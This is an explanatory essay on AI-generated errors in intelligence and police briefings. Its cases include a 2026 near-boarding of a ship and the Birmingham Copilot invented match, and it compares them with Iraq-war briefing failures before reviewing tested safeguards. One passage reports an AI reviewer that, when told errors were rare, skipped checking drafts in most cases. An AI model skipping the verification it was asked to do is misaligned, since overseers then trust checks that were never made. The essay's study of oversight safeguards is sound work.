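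Other outlets' retellings of CNN's article also introduced errors. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces several of CNN's paragraphs, so they can be compared with other outlets' versions. In CNN's text, two sources described the boarding party, and one of those two and a third person described the aircraft. Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, wrote that two sources described the boarding party and "two others" the aircraft, turning three sources into four. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* made the same mistake, and ynet attributed both details to all four sources.

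CNN also cited a single source who called the report "entirely false". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed this claim to CNN's "sources". The Jerusalem Post wrote that an analyst discovered the problem, whereas CNN credited officials who examined the analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post's version is much more reassuring, because in it the analyst caught the mistake rather than circulating it.

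There is no sign that AI caused any of these changes, most of which make the evidence look stronger than it was. People make changes like these when they shorten a text quickly.

### The response in Washington

Neither the US nor the Chinese government had officially commented by 21 September, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for an investigation. They are their party's senior members on the Senate bodies that oversee intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, respectively.

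IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the senators' letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The senators asked that inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to examine the incident and look for other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting not publicly known. They also wanted more of the findings made public.

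The letter does not confirm CNN's account, since it cites public reports and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". The senators' positions give them access to a good deal of classified information, so the fact that they took the account seriously makes it somewhat more credible, but they added no details of their own.

They also asked about an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. If so, the fault differed from the one in the ship report. A model can summarize a file accurately and still mislead a commander if the file is out of date.

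The senators want strong professional standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", although no agency has met such a standard for human errors. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on the use of AI in national security, and for treating governance as an obstacle to adoption.

### Did human review work?

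On the most favourable reading of the ship incident, the officials' review worked. They examined the report, found the error and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive concludes that, because they caught the error in time, the incident was "merely a misuse of resources".

The error was caught very late, after the analyst had missed it, the report had circulated, and commanders had treated it as accurate and sent up aircraft. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had seen many sound reports in that format and had no reason to suspect this one.

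The better reading depends on why officials took a closer look, which no published account explains. If commanders always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, they would probably catch a similar error next time, but if one officer happened to have a doubt, they were lucky to catch this one.

Even a routine check would help less with an ordinary briefing. Someone has to approve an armed boarding before it starts, so there is an obvious moment to ask for the evidence. A paragraph in a morning briefing may only make an official somewhat more suspicious of China, which involves no approval step that would prompt a review.

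CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. Without details, this is weak evidence of how often they happen, but it suggests that the ship incident was not the only one. Schuler adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

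The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and an older case gives some reason for caution. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals. The false accusation caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. The 2026 plan was more dangerous because it involved an armed boarding during a regional war, with no reported agreement from China.

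### A football match that never took place

A British police force made a similar mistake a few months earlier. Less was at stake, but the case is much better documented because Parliament and the police inspectorate both looked into it.

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. In October, the city's Safety Advisory Group, where the council, police and other services consider the risks of public events, decided that no visiting fans should attend. West Midlands Police had supplied the risk assessment, and its material mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham that never took place.

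On 6 January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI. He said an officer had searched a police system for intelligence on previous matches, found nothing relevant, and then used Google. Later that month Guildford corrected this evidence in a letter to the committee, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and that he had learned this only after the hearing.

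The police system correctly returned no record of the match, because there had been no match, but the officer seems to have treated the empty result as a gap to fill. An aide could do the same with the two garrisons hidden by cloud in the Orlem report, even though "unknown" was the best answer anyone had.

A football result is easier to check than almost any other fact in an intelligence report. Anyone with a list of West Ham's past matches could have found the error in a minute or two, and the staff had days. Evidently, an obvious hallucination can go unnoticed even without a tight deadline. The staff may have accepted the match simply because it fitted what the force already believed.

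The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, reviewed the force's work, and the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, reported his findings to the Commons on 14 January. The review criticised the force for confirmation bias and found that it had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans and understated the threat to them. Mahmood told MPs that several of the force's claims about disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam were exaggerated or untrue, including claims about the number of police deployed and about attacks on Muslim communities. The force attributed its account of Amsterdam to conversations with Dutch police, so Copilot did not cause most of the assessment's faults.

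The ban might well have gone ahead without the invented match, because people had already distorted the case for it before Copilot added that one false item. Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired two days later.

The possible implications for accountability are more worrying. A senior official gave Parliament a wrong account of how his force had found a fact, apparently because nobody had told him otherwise. A minister who asks a briefer whether a model contributed to a paper could likewise get a sincere but wrong answer.

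### Daily briefs before the Iraq war

Staffs can badly mislead their leaders even without language models. The best-documented example is the 2002 intelligence on Iraq's weapons, because official inquiries in the United States and Britain compared what leaders and the public read with the classified reporting behind it.

George W. Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. In March 2005 the commission severely criticised the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, but it found the President's Daily Brief and its companion for a wider group of officials, the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief, even more misleading. Both daily briefs were more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate.

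The commission blamed "attention-grabbing headlines and drumbeat of repetition". A busy reader remembers the headline, and repetition made it seem that many sources supported the reports when very few did.

An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, falsely claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports based on what he told German officials.

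Bayes' rule shows how strong the effect of such repetition could be. Suppose an official starts with a 5% belief in the laboratories and treats each report as very weak evidence, only 1.1 times as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. If the official also takes 100 reports for independent ones, the odds rise by a factor of

1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

and the 5% becomes more than 99%. If the official knows that all 100 reports come from one man and counts them once, it becomes about 5.5%. These figures are only illustrative.

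The commission found that leaders received intelligence suggesting that Iraq had weapons programmes but did not always receive later information that cast doubt on it. In May 2002, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another source on mobile laboratories was a fabricator, but his claims still contributed to the October estimate and to Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations in February 2003.

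A brief can summarize a report accurately and still become misleading a month later, if the agency withdraws the report. This failure is hard to find in any single document, and an editor or program that compares the brief with its source text will find that they match.

The commission also thought the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their readers interested. Training that rewards a language model for plain statements over hedged ones could have much the same result, even without that motive.

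Silberman and Robb found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Their mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, so their report can't show how much the briefs contributed to the decision to go to war.

### Caveats lost on the way to the public

The October 2002 estimate was itself rushed. The agencies produced it in less than three weeks and published an unclassified paper on the same subject three days later. In July 2004, the Senate intelligence committee reported on how the two versions differed. The table gives some of the differences.

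| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes in general | "We judge" that Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Purpose of Iraq's drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that it is mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons | No mention of any disagreement |
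| Aluminium tubes, possibly for enriching uranium | Names the agencies that doubt this use | "Some" specialists doubt it |
| Targets for biological weapons | Key judgement does not mention the US homeland | Adds that they potentially include the US homeland |

Several of these changes are small enough to pass for ordinary editing. An editor short of space might cut "we judge" as padding, but without it a judgement reads as a fact. This is a clear case of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

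Replacing the agencies' names with "some" also hid the fact that the Department of Energy was among those with doubts about the tubes. Its laboratories had most of the government's expertise on the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so a reader who knew that the department had doubts would probably have given the dissent much more weight.

The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, which could not see the classified version. Members of Congress could read that version before they voted that month to authorise the war, so the public paper can't have misled all of them in the same way.

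A much shorter document conveyed the dissent better. In 2006, the journalist Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* that the president had received a one-page summary of the estimate, which stated that the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy believed the tubes were more likely intended for conventional weapons. So even a one-page summary can include an important dissent. The administration kept using the tubes as evidence, however, so a caveat may not change what a leader does even when it reaches them.

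In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for the prime minister, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier based on the committee's work. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

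In July 2004, a committee of inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons had left out warnings in the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments that the intelligence was limited. It said readers may have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. Officials believed that the original report referred to battlefield munitions, but the dossier omitted this limit, and some newspapers took the claim to mean that missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus. Butler's committee concluded that the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it was thought to refer to. The summary that turned six launchers from Orlem into "the country is dispersing its missile forces" had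 the same fault.

Butler's committee also criticised the decision to publish the dossier with the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, because this led people to rely on the intelligence more than it warranted. The format of the ship report had a similar effect 24 years later. In both cases, the presentation suggested more careful expert work than had been done, and readers relied on it. The inquiry found no deliberate distortion, so this can happen even when people act in good faith.

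### Old failures and new ones

Most of the errors made in 2025 and 2026 had been made before. Human staffs had dropped hedges, repeated claims from single sources, written headlines that overstated the evidence and looked for facts that suited them. False claims about weapons also predate language models, as the Curveball and Yinhe cases show. The West Midlands assessment would still have been misleading if every government office had banned language models.

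One difference between the two cases is where the false claim entered. Curveball was a source, and intelligence agencies have long experience of asking whether a source had access to what he describes and might have a reason to lie. In the ship case, the analyst may have had accurate intelligence about the cargo, and the false claim appeared during the analysis. Questions about a source's motives do not help there, because a chatbot has no grudge or hope of asylum to put an officer on guard.

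A report's polish has also become a worse guide to its quality. A report in the standard format used to take a trained person some time to write, so readers had some reason to assume its author had thought about it. Suppose a command receives 100 such reports a week and a second person has checked 95 of them. If AI lets analysts send another 100 that nobody has checked, the share of checked reports falls from 95% to 47.5%, and all 200 look the same. An officer who trusts the format because it has always been reliable will take a while to notice the change.

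The evidence that volume is a danger is more indirect. The Pentagon took 20 months to distribute almost 100 reports from Curveball, whereas a model could put one claim into 100 differently worded documents in an afternoon. Readers would find it even harder to see that they all had the same origin. But the ship case and the Birmingham case each depended on a single false item, and repetition played no known part in either. The concern is an inference from what happened in 2002 and what models can now do.

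Officials lose a safeguard when a briefing has no author they can question, but that safeguard is limited. Before Powell's speech to the United Nations, the one American intelligence official known to have met Curveball warned that he might be unreliable. According to the Senate committee, a CIA superior answered that the war was going to happen regardless of what Curveball had said. The false claim went into the speech despite the warning.

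In the ship case, officials could question an analyst, and may have discovered the chatbot's role that way. But the analyst could explain only what the chatbot had been asked and what it had answered. A model asked why it reached a conclusion generates new text, which can be as fluent as the first answer and just as wrong. A human author can also misremember or lie, but colleagues can ask what that person read, whom they spoke to and how sure they were at the time. In Birmingham, it took until January, two months after the match had been played without the visiting fans, to find out that there was no human author.

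## Tests of safeguards for generated briefings

Anyone who had checked would have found that the West Ham match in the Birmingham assessment had no source. Several safeguards for generated briefings make it quicker to check where a claim came from. Others change how the model writes or keep its text out of certain briefings.

### Instructions and structured inputs

Improving an instruction takes only seconds, but asking for accuracy has backfired in at least one large test, so staff should test any standard wording before relying on it. An instruction can also tell the model to review its own draft. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a system that checked its drafts for political balance and factual consistency, with measurable improvements on topics prone to bias. The survey also found that most research in the field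 stops short of producing verified intelligence from the draft.

With structured inputs, the model receives the Orlem report as a form instead of prose. The form has separate fields for the event, source, likelihood, confidence and any dissent, which should make the model less likely to add unsupported details or omit hedges.

*Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) proposes a similar approach for severe-weather forecasts, in which a model would turn a few numbers into plain language. One number records how plausible an outcome is and another how much information the forecasting system lacks, much like likelihood and confidence in ICD 203. Lawson reports a large reduction in hallucination in preliminary work but gives no figures. Filling in the form takes time, and any caveat the person leaves out never reaches the model.

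### The supporting passage beside each claim

A source-linked summary shows the editor the passage that supposedly supports each claim. If the draft states that "the country is dispersing its missile forces" and the linked passage mentions only six launchers from one garrison, the editor can easily see the overgeneralisation. Links also expose hallucinations, because no passage will support them. Links do little to reveal omissions, such as a dissent left out of the summary, because they are attached only to claims the summary includes.

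*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 academic reviewers, of whom 178 named lack of time as a difficulty in checking citations. The reviewers mainly wanted help finding and judging the evidence, rather than a program that did all the checking.

*Traceable Text* (2024) tested links from phrases in a summary to passages in the source. Readers answered questions faster and more accurately with the links, particularly when the summary contained hallucinations. The test covered only one kind of document and a narrow kind of question.

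Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured the time more closely. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant to each answer. The last group saw an explanation of why the answer was right. The researchers told this group that a different AI had written the explanation, but they had used the same model for both. The figures in the table's final column are approximate because they were calculated from the published averages.

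| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Answers they accepted | Wrong answers they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The explanations were quick to read, but they led people to accept far too many wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly suffered because most of the answers were right, so a manager who looked only at that figure would miss the problem. The researchers had told the model to justify the answers, and a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

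At these speeds, an editor would need about 17 minutes to check a 30-sentence page against paragraphs and 23 minutes against full articles. Intelligence reports may well take longer than news articles.

It seems safer to have a separate search program find the supporting passages than to have the model pick them, because a model that has misread a report can highlight the passage it misread. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts that its own answers relied on, and students took about 47 seconds to check each answer. They judged 84% of the right answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones.

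An editor should also read the lines around each linked passage. The sentence "Six missile launchers have left Orlem, likely for an exercise" would link to two lines of the report that fully support it, but the low confidence appears in the next line.

### Training a model to match its hedges to its confidence

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning retrains a model so that its hedges match its own confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had each model answer each quiz question ten times. They measured its confidence in an answer as the share of its other answers that did not contradict it. They added "likely" to an answer at 60% and "very likely" at 85%, then trained the model on these hedged answers so that it would add the hedges itself.

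For a single response, they scored the result as

match = 1 − average gap between the certainty the wording conveys and the model's confidence

The overall score is the average across levels of confidence, so a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5, and one whose hedges match its confidence perfectly gets 1. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 before the training and up to 0.78 after it. Asking the model to express uncertainty, without the training, raised its score only to 0.58. The training lowered the share of correct answers by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the variant and the set of questions.

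Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took another two and a half on a single advanced chip. After that, the method takes none of an editor's time. But the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so someone would have to repeat the training often and on much larger models. A staff that rents a commercial model may not be able to retrain it.

This method is better suited to answering questions than to summarising. A model asked ten times what the Orlem launchers are doing may answer "an exercise" every time because that is the explanation in the report. Because the answers agree, the training would push it towards writing "certain", even though the analysts had low confidence in that explanation. Eikema and colleagues tested only short quiz answers, so it is unknown whether this would happen in summaries. Copying the analysts' own estimative language seems safer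 for a summary.

### A second model that checks each claim

An automated checker splits a draft into claims and uses a second model to judge whether the source text supports each one. Such checks are still necessary. In Vectara's ranking from late October 2026, the latest models from four leading American developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising documents.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that their company sells. It combines the verdicts of three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. They ran it on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. On average across 11 collections of claims, it caught 77% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18% of the supported ones. One of the three models, used alone, caught 67% and wrongly rejected 11%. The combined checker's overall score was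 level with that of the best published system, so these rates are probably close to the best available.

The collection most like a briefing pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. On this collection, the checker flagged 33 of 57 unsupported claims (58%) and wrongly rejected 5% of the supported ones.

Whether that is good enough depends on how rare errors are. Take the illustrative page of 30 sentences, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, which has 0.6 errors on average. At the news-article rates, the checker would flag

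0.6 × 58% ≈ 0.35 real errors and 29.4 × 5% ≈ 1.5 correct sentences

About one flag in five would mark a real error. At the average rates for all 11 collections, the checker would flag nearly six sentences a page, and about one flag in 12 would be correct. Checking six flags at 33 seconds each would take a little over three minutes, far less than checking the whole page, but the checker would still miss roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the errors. An editor who assumes the unflagged sentences are correct could be worse off than one without a checker.

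AI reviewers may also skip checks if the user lets them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that contained one planted wrong figure or none, and could look up lines in the original accounts. When told that only 2% of drafts had a wrong figure, it checked nothing in about three out of four cases. With nine lookups, it caught every wrong figure. Staff should therefore require a check of every claim rather than let the model decide which ones to check.

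### Why omissions are harder to detect

When a fact is missing, a checker, like a human editor, has no claim to look up. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also cites research that attributes part of the problem to the transformer design, in which a model can attend to words that are present but not easily to missing ones.

The study tested eight versions of an AI judge on 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had one fact added, altered or removed. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note lower than the correct one 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact had been removed, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the request and taking several votes did not solve the problem.

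Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the original conversation, then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which did everything in a single request, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. They failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, so they might pass a briefing that cut a dissent from the main judgement but alluded to it further down.

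Karkehabadi and colleagues' method changes one fact in the source and measures the effect on the summary's probability. It distinguished summaries with the fact from those without it 76% to 83% of the time. This fell to about 60% after they corrected for the method's sensitivity to rewording alone.

### Checking drafts against ICD 203

Nobody appears to have published results on how well generated summaries comply with ICD 203. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned the directive's nine standards into a scorecard for AI systems, but it predates the current models. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which comes from an Air Force intelligence office, is a research proposal on how to verify that generated summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources, and it reports no tests.

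Studies with real analysts have mostly measured whether they like the tools. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten intelligence analysts and two Canadian government decision-makers tried a system that generates situation reports. Most found it easy to use, but that is little evidence of whether the reports kept their caveats.

A simple program could check some of the directive's rules in seconds, flagging a missing confidence level, a probability word outside the official table, or a sentence that states both likelihood and confidence. But a summary that changed the analysts' "low confidence" to "high confidence" would pass all three checks. The program would have to compare the summary with the source to catch that error.

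### Labels on generated text

A label tells readers that a model contributed to a text. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around some of its products. According to Station HYPO, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, suggested that it was the first American intelligence agency to do so routinely, and that these products circulate at the highest levels of government. The intelligence community also has a standard for how officers should cite AI-generated material, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*.

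Labelling text as AI-generated takes almost no time, but the tests suggest that it does little to protect readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy and told them that an AI model or a human expert had written it, or told them nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) surveyed British adults, who rated labelled text as less accurate, but the label had no significant effect on whether they supported the policy the text described.

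The participants were members of the public reading about ordinary policies, and an intelligence officer might take a label more seriously. A label would still help trace errors afterwards. In Birmingham, it might have shown at once where the invented match came from.

### A list of what was left out, read against the source

A staff could require every summary to come with a short list of what it leaves out. For the Orlem summary, the list would include the low confidence, the dissent and the two garrisons hidden by cloud. An official could read it in a few seconds.

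No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a list improves an official's decisions, but researchers have tested machine-generated lists for editors. Lin and colleagues' program took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per hospital summary. Clinicians confirmed only slightly more than half of its top candidates as real omissions, so editors would spend a good part of their time checking candidates that turn out not to be omissions.

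The list of what the official needs to know could instead come from a second reader who sees only the source text. An editor would then check that the draft covers everything on the list. An editor who starts from a reassuring draft tends to stay close to it, and the second reader avoids this by not seeing the draft.

There don't seem to be any tests of this with people either. The closest evidence comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which a model checked a note better when it listed the facts first. A second reader can read about five pages in ten minutes, so a longer source would require more readers or a decision about which pages to skip.

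### Planted errors that measure the catch rate

A staff can run a seeded-error audit, planting errors as researchers do to measure how many its reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies use these audits to measure how many flaws get past both their monitoring software and their human reviewers. It cites a precedent from American medical laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

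The audit also gives a rough estimate of the real errors in the drafts:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ catch rate

If editors find 8 of 20 planted errors (40%) and 10 real ones, there were probably about 25 real errors, and the editors missed about 15. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, so they may have missed between 6 and 36 real errors. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

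That assumption is hard to meet. AI systems immediately found the first set of errors Litvak planted in the papers, and making harder ones required deleting text. A briefing audit should therefore include deleted caveats as well as false statements.

Planting errors might also keep editors alert, because people miss a larger share of them when they are rare, but nobody appears to have tested this on a briefing staff. The audit takes time to prepare, and a planted error could reach an official. A staff could avoid that risk by using invented reports on quiet days, though editors who know it is an exercise will probably read more carefully than usual.

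### Keeping generated text out of some briefings

The 2024 framework in ETO AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* barred US agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI outputs without a warning that readers would recognise, and from removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decisions. A new directive replaced the memorandum in June 2026 and, according to ExecutiveGov, also rescinded the associated guidance. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new directive has no comparable framework.

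The old rule on warnings would have missed many cases, because a paragraph edited by an aide is arguably no longer based "solely" on AI. A stricter rule could bar generated text from any page that supports a decision about nuclear forces. That would keep the model's errors off the page, but staff could still bring in false claims from other documents or drop caveats themselves. A milder rule would require staff to send the source text with the summary. This takes almost no time, and the briefer can use the source text to answer questions even if the official never opens it.

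The main objection to a ban is that staff will use the tools anyway, as an officer in Birmingham did without the chief constable's knowledge. Hidden use would be worse than open use, because nobody would label the text or know to check it. GovExec (2026) reports that the new directive reflects a growing view in the White House that the security agencies are adopting AI too slowly.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues argue in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* that choosing not to use AI risks breaking the British principle that assessments should cover all the relevant information, because people can't read everything an agency collects.

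Both objections are strong against a general ban but weaker against a narrow one, which would still let staff use models to find the important reports among thousands before a person writes the final page. Writing that page by hand takes a few minutes longer than generating it, but it requires reading the source, a step that editors of generated drafts tend to skip. A narrow ban would work better if staff could admit to using a model without fear of punishment. None of these limits has been tested on a crisis staff.

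### What a staff could do in thirty minutes

The following plan is an inference from these tests, nearly all of which come from civilian settings. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole. It assumes an editor, a second reader, a source of up to five pages and a draft of 15 sentences.

| Minutes | Editor | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Copies the main judgement, confidence level and any dissent word for word, and has a model draft the rest with a passage beside each claim | Starts reading the source without seeing the draft |
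| 3–13 | Checks every sentence against its passage and the lines around it, starting with those an automated checker has flagged | Lists what the official needs to know |
| 13–20 | Compares the draft with the list, and with a second list that a model has made from the source | Helps to compare them |
| 20–27 | Corrects the draft | Checks the corrections against the source |
| 27–30 | Attaches the source text and a note of what the model wrote and what people checked | Tells the briefer which caveats matter most |

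Checking 15 sentences at 33 seconds each takes just over eight minutes, so the plan leaves some time to spare. It omits model-written explanations, which made people worse at catching errors, and plants errors only on quieter days. If the source is longer than five pages, the second reader should start with the main judgements and dissents, and the note should list the pages nobody read.

If only one person is available, they should read the source and write the list before opening the draft. Links and claim checkers can then help find false statements, but they won't reveal a dissent that the draft left out.
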